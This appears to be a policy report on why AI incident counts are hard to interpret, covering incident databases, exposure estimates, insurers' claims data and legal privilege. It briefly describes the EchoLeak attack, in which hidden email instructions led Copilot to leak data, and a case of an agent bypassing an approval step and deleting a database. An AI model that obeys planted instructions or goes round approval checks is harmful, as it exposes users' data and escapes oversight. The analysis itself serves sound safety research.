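Even if a regional newspaper reports the story, a database still has to pick it up. The AIM draws on international news outlets, and the AIID needs a contributor who reads Portuguese or uses a translation tool. Finally, the story has to be within scope. It describes a pattern across hundreds of applicants, but the AIID's editors look for discrete incidents. AIR would exclude the case because AIR leaves out non-generative systems that decide eligibility.

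By contrast, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. The reply was shocking, in English and obviously from an AI system, and the student could show it to a reporter.

Losses at each stage multiply. If half of the harms that reached each of the six stages passed it, one in 64 would reach a database. If a deployer then started to keep complete logs, so that every harm passed the recording stage, its entries would double with no change in harm. This effect is called detection bias.

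### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries in a year is roughly a product of three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

If a database has 100 entries one year and 200 the next, people may be using AI twice as much, AI may have become twice as dangerous per use, or journalists may be reporting twice as large a share of incidents. We can't tell which from the count alone. Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*.

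Exposure is mostly unknown outside driving, where companies publish the miles their vehicles drive. For deepfakes, nobody knows how many exist or how many people see them. For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. But we would need the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

Medicine has several possible measures of exposure, and they give very different rates of harm. Suppose AI contributes to harming 10 patients at a hospital in a year. That year, the hospital's AI systems produce 200,000 outputs, clinicians make 5,000 decisions with AI advice, and 1,000 patients have some contact with AI. The rate is 0.005% per output, 0.2% per decision and 1% per patient.

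The choice of exposure measure can change whether a safety practice appears to reduce harm. Suppose the hospital stops showing clinicians the model's low-confidence outputs, which halves the number of outputs, and the number of patients harmed falls from 10 to 8. Harm per patient has dropped by a fifth, but harm per output has risen from 5 to 8 per 100,000. An analyst who measured exposure by outputs would conclude that the practice had made things worse.

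### A method for separating use from danger

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use public data to estimate harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. This prevents some confusion, since "are chatbots harming teenagers?" could refer to suicides, bad replies or hours of lost sleep.

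The analyst then estimates both quantities for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. At the first of four tiers, an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes, gives the number directly. At the second, the analyst combines partial sources, and incident databases supply a minimum for harm. At the third, experts give a plausible range. At the fourth, the analyst abstains because the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree.

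The direction of the two trends then gives one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

To their credit, Mengesha and colleagues label three of their five cases "unclassifiable". One of the three covers AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but the size of the firm was unknown for most of the sector's breaches. Exposure was just as hard to estimate, because attackers don't report failed attempts.

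### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed case covers conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to count the times an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and to compare 2024 with 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AIID. The search found two matching incidents in 2024, both suicides, and 12 in 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests, and three were composite reports that each described many events.

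The language model also estimated how many harms each entry covered, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total comes from two of the composite reports. One assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI's figure counts people whom a bad reply could hurt, whether or not they received one, so it seems to measure exposure even though it was included in the count of harm.

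The AIM produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports. The harm count therefore rose from 2 to at least 10,014, from 8 to 77, or from 1 to 3, depending on the database and how it was cleaned. The method's own rule for database searches is to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues still cite the databases as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

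That estimate comes mostly from OpenAI's figures, in three steps.

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
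3. OpenAI had also tested its models on difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from the results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. The classification is Mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

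The weights come from a simulation in which the harm estimates can be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Both factors are rough judgements. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulated draws. The method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the draws differ in direction, so the 58.6% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell.

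### Whether falling harm per use means that safeguards work

Mengesha and colleagues write that a Mitigating result suggests existing safeguards are working. For chatbots and self-harm, this is close to circular, because they calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rate. Dividing harm by the number of conversations gives back the failure rate, so the fall from 60% to about 33% is the improvement in OpenAI's tests, averaged over the year. The calculation uses no data on what happened to users. If the failure rate had stayed at 60%, the same method would have given 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million.

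The tests may well reflect a real improvement. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT did, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. That assumption matters more now because ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%.

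Annual totals also don't show when harm per conversation fell. On these assumptions, it did not change for 19 months, then dropped sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. From January 2024 to December 2025, the number of users grew about sevenfold and the failure rate fell from 60% to 8%, so monthly harm ended about 5% lower, even though the annual totals show a large rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a reversal within a period.

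Even with perfect data, harm per use can fall when no safeguard has improved. Suppose that in the first year, all 1 million relevant conversations take place on a companion app that responds badly half the time. In the second year, the app has another 1 million, and 3 million more take place on a general assistant that responds badly 10% of the time. The overall rate of bad responses falls from 50% to 20%, although neither product has changed.

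If safeguards did cause the fall, the trend doesn't show which ones. A new model may come with different training data, instructions and filters all at once. Separating their effects would take a randomised comparison of conversations, which only the developer can run.

### What the databases leave out

The databases rarely record which safety practices were in force, which is their biggest gap for judging those practices. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 incidents from the AIAAIC, criticises existing classifications for giving too little insight into what contributes to incidents. Better editing can only partly fix this, because the editors work from news stories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about causes and technical details as unavoidable.

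AIR has fields for controls, but for 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't reveal what happened to any control. Successes are also missing, since a filter that blocks an attack rarely makes the news. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, state that their registry can't show whether controls work.

One of their results could easily mislead. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those in which a person had to approve the agent's actions. But 23 of the 25 records with approval are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, which almost never have a victim, and the other two both involved real harm. The difference therefore doesn't show that human approval prevents harm.

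Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the shares in the full registry for how each event became known. The adjusted shares were 41% with approval and 45% for fully autonomous agents, though the approval figure depends partly on one or two records.

AIR labels an agent by how independently it acted during the event, not by how the product is supposed to work. If an agent bypasses an approval step and deletes a database, the record may therefore count as one without human approval. Some failures of human approval could then fall into the group meant to show what happens without it.

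The databases also leave out organisations that had no incident. Suppose that 30% of deployers with an incident required human approval. If 60% of all comparable deployers require it, those with approval have incidents at about 0.29 times the rate of the others. If only 30% of all comparable deployers require it, the two groups have incidents at the same rate. The incident data are identical in both cases, so an analyst would also need a decent sample of deployers with no reported incident to tell them apart.

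### What company filings add

Companies' reports to investors might fill part of the gap. US-listed companies must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, then checked whether the types matched.

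For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Coverage depended heavily on who bears the harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

These warnings are a poor proxy for safety practices. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents and Alphabet before 44%. Tesla's rate is higher because its filings warn about crashes, which isn't evidence that it had better safeguards.

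Companies also don't seem to write warnings in response to their own incidents. Companies began to disclose a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of such an incident at the same company. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that many legal departments were responding to the same news, more than that companies were learning from their mistakes.

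Most incidents in the combined data (6,771 of 9,001) also involve no company that files with the US regulator. OpenAI, for example, is privately held, and it is linked to more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that involve misuse, the records don't identify a developer or deployer, so an analyst wouldn't know whose practices to look up even if every company published them.

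### What an entry would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the information investigators need to identify the cause of an incident with an agent, and notes that the AIID and the AIM contain almost none of it. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. We can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway.

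The first three items below follow their proposal. The others are what an analyst would also need to compare safety practices.

- The exact version of the model and of the system around it, with a log of recent changes. Otherwise a model update could pass for the effect of a new practice.
- A log of activity: the user's request, any outside content the agent read, its reasoning, and its actions with times.
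- The tools the agent could use and the permissions it had. AIR has a field for tool access, and it is "unknown" in all 487 records.
- The safety practices in force on the day, and whether each one worked, failed, or was switched off.
- The date the harm began. When Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the one in the database was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents more than 485 days later. A deployer could easily adopt a practice in between and seem to have had it all along.
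- The size of the harm, and the amount of use over the same period.

Much of this information is sensitive, and some of it is kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a rule violation. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Incidents typically take 117 days to reach a database, and the developer's logs may be gone by then unless someone at the company noticed the incident and saved them.

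Somebody would also have to ask organisations that had no incident the same questions about practices and use. Journalists have little reason to do that, but insurers already question every applicant.

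## What insurers know about AI losses, and whether they will use it

Insurers have so far asked applicants little about AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market in London. The association said most answers rested on opinion because underwriters collect little data on clients' use of AI and often can't tell whether a client uses it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the survey as a sign that insurers have no sound way to price AI risk.

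Insurers also have little data on AI losses. AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data, according to a press release from the insurer Allianz on LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026). Yet businesses ranked AI second in Allianz's 2026 survey of the risks that worry them, up from tenth a year earlier.

Either AI has caused few insured losses so far, or insurers have paid for many without labelling them as AI losses. Allianz leans towards the second view. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but nobody can measure the other losses without labels, and Allianz has some interest in a high estimate because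 it sells insurance.

### How AI losses scatter across policies

A company usually buys several insurance policies. Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacks and data breaches. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a firm's advice or service costs a client money. Product liability insurance pays when a product injures someone or damages property. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or regulators pursue a company's managers.

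The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has sorted possible AI losses by the type of insurance policy that would cover them. If a bank's AI system discriminates against borrowers, their claims fall under professional liability. If its trading algorithm makes large errors and the share price drops, shareholders may sue, and that claim falls under directors' and officers' insurance. An analyst studying whether closer human review of the bank's AI systems reduces harm would need both claims. The two claims could be in different departments or at different insurers, and neither file would necessarily mention AI.

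Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, so the insurer may pay for an AI loss it never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Allianz is building a system to label claims in all its lines of business by the part AI played. It has four categories:

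- Direct losses, in which an AI system itself does the harm. In one case, a crash victim alleges that a truck's driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.
- Related losses, in which AI matters but the loss comes from a legal or management failure. The main example is "AI washing", when a company exaggerates its use of AI and shareholders sue.
- Accelerated losses, in which criminals use AI. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call deceived an employee.
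- Dependency losses, in which something else fails and reliance on AI makes the damage worse. When an outage cut off a large retailer's AI forecasting and warehouse systems, its staff went back to paper and picked the wrong products.

These distinctions matter for judging safety practices. Testing a driver-assistance system before release might prevent a crash, but it can't stop executives from exaggerating to investors. No safeguard on Arup's own AI systems could have stopped a fake call made with someone else's AI. If an insurer used one label for all four, a practice's effect would be hard to detect because the data would include claims it could never have prevented.

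Even good labels depend on what investigators can prove. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of losses in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it, such as losses from phishing emails that criminals may have written with AI. Employees also use public AI tools without telling anyone. Labelled claims are therefore open to detection bias. Deployers that log their AI systems' actions will seem to have more AI claims because investigators can prove AI's role more often.

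An analyst could get around this by comparing all claims, whether or not they are labelled as AI-related. But if AI causes 2% of a group's claims, a practice that halves those claims lowers the total by only 1%. The analyst would need around 76,000 claims in each group to distinguish that difference from chance.

### Lawsuit counts and surveys

Insurers lack claims data, so they use counts of lawsuits and reported incidents instead. Most of the figures below come from CSIS and Hinton. The total for generative AI lawsuits comes from Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

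| Compiled by | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo, an AI insurance start-up | US lawsuits involving generative AI | More than 700 from 2020 to 2025 |
| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses | About 800 in 2025, up 140% in a year |
| Cornerstone Research | AI-related lawsuits by groups of shareholders | 7 in 2023, 16 in 2025 |
| The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability | AI-related lawsuits by groups of shareholders | 22 from January to August 2026 |
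| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reported AI incidents | 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024, 453 in 2025 |
| Stanford AI Index | Reported AI incidents | 362 in 2025, up 55% in a year |

Wolfe Research counted more lawsuits in one year than Testudo did in six, so the two must define an AI lawsuit very differently. Testudo's best-known figure, growth of 978% between 2021 and 2025, refers to the cumulative total, which can't fall even when people file fewer lawsuits. That growth rate implies a starting total of only about 65 cases. The shareholder lawsuits seem to be rising quickly, though the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from different sources.

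Lawsuits are also a poor guide to what happens to ordinary deployers. Patents and copyright are the two largest categories Risk & Insurance lists from Testudo's data, and artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers by mid-2026. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deployers rarely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Yet only deployers are numerous enough for the kind of comparison Marsh McLennan made.

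Surveys mostly record what people expect. In a survey of 250 insurance professionals in 25 countries by Allianz and The D&O Diary, 92% said that poor AI governance makes claims against directors more likely. It is sensible to believe that safety practices reduce claims, but the early lists of recommended cyber controls were also sensible, and some of those controls later did less well than expected.

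### Published AI claims experience

As of December 2026, no insurer appears to have published claims data that link an AI safety practice to fewer or smaller claims. Two published findings could be mistaken for such evidence.

The first comes from Allianz, whose claims analysis shows materially lower breach and business interruption costs at organisations that use AI-driven tools for prevention and detection. These are security tools that protect a company against hackers, not against its own AI systems. Allianz adds that an attack that ends in data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim contains early, but this figure does not measure how often the tools lead to early containment.

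The second is a claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Hinton (2026) reports it in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, from an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI. The figure covers only incidents that happened, so it leaves out any that the controls prevented. It is still a reasonable warning against reusing the cyber questionnaire, since controls such as multi-factor authentication don't stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

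In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, the most detailed map of the market, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They used brochures, regulatory filings and press reports, but no claims data. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public description named it, and they acknowledge that the insurer might not pay under the actual contract.

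### What specialist insurers could learn

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Every claim on these policies is an AI claim, which solves the labelling problem. The table shows what each insurer should learn from its product. The last column is an inference from what the product pays for.

| Insurer | When it pays | Data on practices | Data on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level | Its own evaluation of the system | Error rates over time, and the size of each shortfall |
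| Armilla (backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital) | An AI system underperforms, produces false output or breaks regulations | Repeated assessments of the model, with a review of training data and operational controls | Claims by type of failure |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Someone sues a company over its use of generative AI | Presumably answers on the application | Lawsuits and legal costs |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | An AI agent causes a loss | Audits against its own standard, AIUC-1 | Claims from agents it insures |
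| Beazley | A loss falls under one of its policies | Answers to structured questions about AI governance | Claims, if it records AI's role |

Munich Re probably has the best measurements, because it can see how many predictions a system made and how many were wrong. But error rates don't measure harm. For example, Munich Re insures an AI tool that screens mortgages, and a small drop in the tool's accuracy could hurt many borrowers or almost none, depending on who checks its output.

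Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it pays for lawsuits filed during the policy period. A lawsuit filed in 2028 may concern something a company's chatbot did in 2026, and the company may have replaced the chatbot and its safeguards since then. To know what was in place in 2026, Testudo would need the answers from the company's old application, whether that went to Testudo or to an earlier insurer.

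Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company combines a standard, audits and insurance. That should give it unusually good records of practices, but if every agent must pass the same audit to get cover, AIUC will have no claims from agents that failed it. It could still compare agents that barely passed with those that passed easily, if the auditors record more than pass or fail.

Armilla argues that pricing based on past claims is inherently backward-looking, and relies on technical evaluation and trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. This makes sense for a new risk, but Armilla will eventually need claims data to check whether its evaluations predict losses.

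These specialist products are small. Armilla's limit is $25 million per policyholder and AIUC's is $50 million. AXA XL, a large insurer, has offered AI cover as an addition to its cyber policy since October 2024, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Most deployers are more like a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT, which would not qualify.

General insurers may therefore learn more than the specialists, if they choose to. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley asks about practices, and Allianz is building labels for claims. An insurer that both asked about practices and labelled claims, across thousands of ordinary policies, would have roughly the kind of data on AI that Marsh McLennan had on cyber in 2023.

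### How exclusions and low limits remove claims

Much of the general insurance market is instead moving toward excluding AI from coverage. US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, the news site The Information reported in April 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Insurers with approval may not have started using the exclusions. AIG, for instance, has approval but says it has no plans to use it.

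Some AI exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer with this clause can deny a claim just because somebody alleged that AI was involved, without finding out which safeguards the company had or why they failed. Many companies won't bother to file, and those that do have a reason to describe the loss without mentioning AI. The insurer would then receive fewer AI claims, and the ones it paid would be the hardest to recognise as AI losses.

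But exclusions could also produce better data in the long run. Insurers removed cyber losses from general policies in the 2000s and 2010s, and a separate cyber insurance market developed. Claims from that market now make it possible to compare security controls. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to follow the same path and think that worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, said they need cover for AI threats. Whether the exclusions improve or worsen the data depends on how many of these companies buy a separate policy. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and in the meantime excluded losses that no other policy covers produce no claims.

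Low coverage limits create a different problem by hiding the size of losses above them. Some insurers cover AI losses under a cyber policy but pay only up to a small part of its overall limit. If that part is $250,000, losses of $300,000 and $3 million both appear in the records as $250,000. A response plan that reduced a $3 million loss to $300,000 would therefore appear to have had no effect.

The largest developers need more cover than the insurance market offers. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, while plaintiffs are suing it for billions. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive would have detailed data on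 the developer's losses, but it would have only one client to learn from and no obvious reason to share what it learns.

Contracts also move losses away from the developers whose practices may have caused them. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a customer that pays $200,000 a year loses $5 million because of a fault in the model, OpenAI owes it at most $200,000. The other $4.8 million will appear in the customer's insurance records, if anywhere. An analyst who compared developers by their own insurance claims would miss most of the harm.

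### The dispute over whether insurers will learn

Even if insurers build up data on AI claims, they might make little use of it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers made little use of theirs. These insurers assessed applicants with long questionnaires that missed how firms had configured their security controls, and brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Because insurers couldn't tell careful firms from careless ones, they based most premiums on revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for generative AI and agents, but not for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent enough to learn from and hard to hide.

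This kind of pricing gives firms little reason to improve. A company might pay a premium of $100,000, based on its revenue and sector. It could spend $20,000 a year to have staff approve its AI agent's payments, which would cut its expected insured losses from $60,000 to $30,000. If the premium doesn't change, the insurer gains $30,000 and the company is $20,000 worse off, minus any savings on losses the policy doesn't cover.

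Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have more information than this suggests. Every new risk lacks loss data at first, and testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than anyone could stress-test a nuclear plant. Cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and agree on requiring some controls. Trout also argues that even crude premiums restrain companies, because they rise with a company's activity. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without its funding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the longer paper behind the reply, lists the Centre for the Governance of AI among its funders.

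The cyber insurance record mostly supports Schwarcz and Wolff on pricing. It also suggests that the insurers were being reasonable, because one of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim. An insurer can profit from revenue-based premiums without knowing which controls work, which may be why the industry took so long to find out.

But insurers can also reward good practice by refusing cover to firms that lack it. They did this after ransomware losses surged, and it gave firms a much stronger incentive than a small discount. Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion that firms had little incentive to invest seems too strong for those years.

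Insurers' agreement on controls is weaker evidence than Trout suggests. Trout takes it as proof that insurers can identify lasting protections, but they settled on the controls before they had compared claims. When Marsh McLennan compared firms, the apparent benefit of multi-factor authentication was modest.

Trout's argument is stronger on scanning. Coalition found in its own data that policyholders with unresolved critical vulnerabilities file more claims, and a scan can detect many of these vulnerabilities without a questionnaire. CSIS maintains that cyber underwriters never acquired tools to see inside a client's security. Both are partly right, because scans from outside miss internal controls. Similarly, an AI insurer could test a client's public chatbot with simulated attacks every week and still not know which databases the client's internal agents can delete.

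The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't evaluate the most advanced AI models, because developers restrict access to them and the public benchmarks are too easy to distinguish between them. Trout would probably answer that insurers have handled harder cases. With very little data, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. This is an impressive example of pricing a whole industry's risk, but it doesn't show that the insurers knew which safety practices at a plant reduced that risk.

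Trout's argument about activity depends on what the premium is based on. If an insurer charges per AI task, a company that doubles its use of agents pays about twice as much and may reconsider, but if the insurer charges by revenue, the company can double its use and pay the same. Under silent cover, the premium doesn't depend on AI use at all. Trout cites the profitability of cyber insurance as a sign that crude pricing works, but an insurer can be profitable even if its clients haven't cut back on risky activity. Even if premiums did lead companies to use AI less, the insurer would still not know which practices reduce harm.

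Both sides agree that an insurer may pay a claim without learning whether a safeguard listed on the customer's application was switched on. After a cyberattack, insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because opposing lawyers could use the record in court. Trout sees no real remedy except changes in public policy, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability. Both sides welcome California's 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report their safeguards.

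## Why incidents go unreported, and what could change that

Suppose a bank's AI agent pays a batch of forged invoices, and an engineer discovers that a colleague had switched off human approval a month earlier to save time. A record of that would be very useful to an analyst studying human approval. But if a customer sues in a US court, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A memo by the engineer could then become the customer's best evidence that the bank was careless.

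If a bank's AI system sends out mistaken payments, the bank's lawyers have good reason to ask the engineer to explain what happened by phone instead of in a memo. If the memo would raise the chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by five percentage points, its expected cost to the bank is $500,000, while much of the benefit goes to other banks that could avoid the same mistake. But a phone call may leave no record. A year later the engineer may have left, and nobody at the bank may remember whether the approval step was turned on when the payments went out.

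Companies can keep some documents out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and it can extend to an outside expert the lawyer hires. A related rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Courts often refuse to protect an investigation the company would have done anyway for business reasons. So a company that wants protection puts lawyers in charge of the investigation and withholds the findings from anyone if sharing them might forfeit that protection.

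### What cyber lawyers keep off paper

There is good evidence that this happens after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

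Two court decisions, one involving the bank Capital One in 2020 and the other the convenience store chain Rutter's in 2021, made lawyers doubt that they could keep written reports confidential. Such reports then became rarer. One lawyer received them in about 75% of cases before the Capital One decision and in fewer than 25% afterwards.

Lawyers also influence what the remaining reports contain. Several didn't want written recommendations, because if an investigator lists nine fixes and the client makes three, a plaintiff could use the other six against the client after the next breach. One investigator had learned never to comment on a client's security, especially in writing, even if the client had no multi-factor authentication. Anyone studying whether multi-factor authentication works would need to know which clients lacked it.

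The written reports are also a biased sample. Lawyers were more likely to allow a report when the victim had good security, and less likely when its security was very poor. Suppose 100 firms suffer a breach, and 40 of them had multi-factor authentication. If investigators write reports for half of those 40 but only a tenth of the other 60, the archive will hold 20 reports on firms that had it and 6 on firms that didn't. A researcher who read all 26 would conclude that 77% of victims had multi-factor authentication, rather than 40%, and would greatly underestimate how well it prevents breaches.

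Insurers almost never receive investigators' written findings. One broker described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but wouldn't hand over copies or let anyone photograph the screen. Usually a lawyer phones the insurer and passes on what the client heard from the investigator, which one insurer compared to a game of telephone. An underwriter whose company lost heavily to ransomware in 2020 said it had rebuilt its approach to the risk from personal understanding, "not from real data".

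Insurers accept this partly because they often pay for the lawsuit too, so a damaging report would also hurt them. They also worry about losing clients to less demanding rivals, and some admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a forensic report. But insurers that insist can get the reports, as one foreign insurer did by refusing to pay a claim until it saw the report. Another had drafted a policy that would require clients to hand over every report, but it wasn't yet promoting that policy.

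When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided whether showing a report to a cyber insurer forfeits privilege. Guidance for lawyers on JD Supra still warns that sharing findings broadly, including with insurers or regulators, can forfeit it.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. They also think many lawyers exaggerate the legal risk, because most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. The law firms most concerned with secrecy got most of their work through insurers and typically handled small incidents, which rarely lead to expensive litigation. Stressing privilege may help these firms stay in charge of investigations, but lawyers who have seen a court order the release of a report have a less self-serving reason to be careful.

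Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep investigation materials confidential whether or not a lawyer was in charge, and in return require a breached firm to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Under that rule, the bank could keep the engineer's candid opinions private, which an analyst comparing safety practices wouldn't need, while disclosing that approval was off from 3 March to 4 April.

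### Why AI companies and governments hold back

AI developers probably have a stronger incentive to stay silent than hacked companies do. A hacked company can present itself as the victim of a crime, but a record of harm from an AI system is usually about the developer's own product. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this is the main reason companies have not shared incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them, but after eight years that has mostly not happened.

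A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and a company's catalogue of AI incidents lists harms along with the company's own account of their causes. The legal risk is also growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a result that could affect roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims.

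Companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flaws in models. A developer could use these to judge a safety practice, for example by comparing complaints per million conversations before and after it changes its misuse filter. But complaint counts are subject to detection bias, since a company that adds a "report" button will receive more complaints without having caused more harm.

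Governments face a different obstacle, which is that a list of harmful products exposes powerful companies to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish such data, and that authority is still contested. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this helps everyone, but there is no comparable tradition of publishing data on the harm software causes.

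McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. McGregor also proposes that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later.

The advice to companies is realistic and may well make products safer, but it would do little to help anyone compare practices across companies. A requirement such as "the agent must not pay new suppliers without approval" doesn't show how often things went wrong before, and outsiders wouldn't see even the requirement. Starting with security would cover EchoLeak, the flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft's Copilot, but not a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a lender's model that turns down people from certain postcodes.

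### What the law requires companies to report

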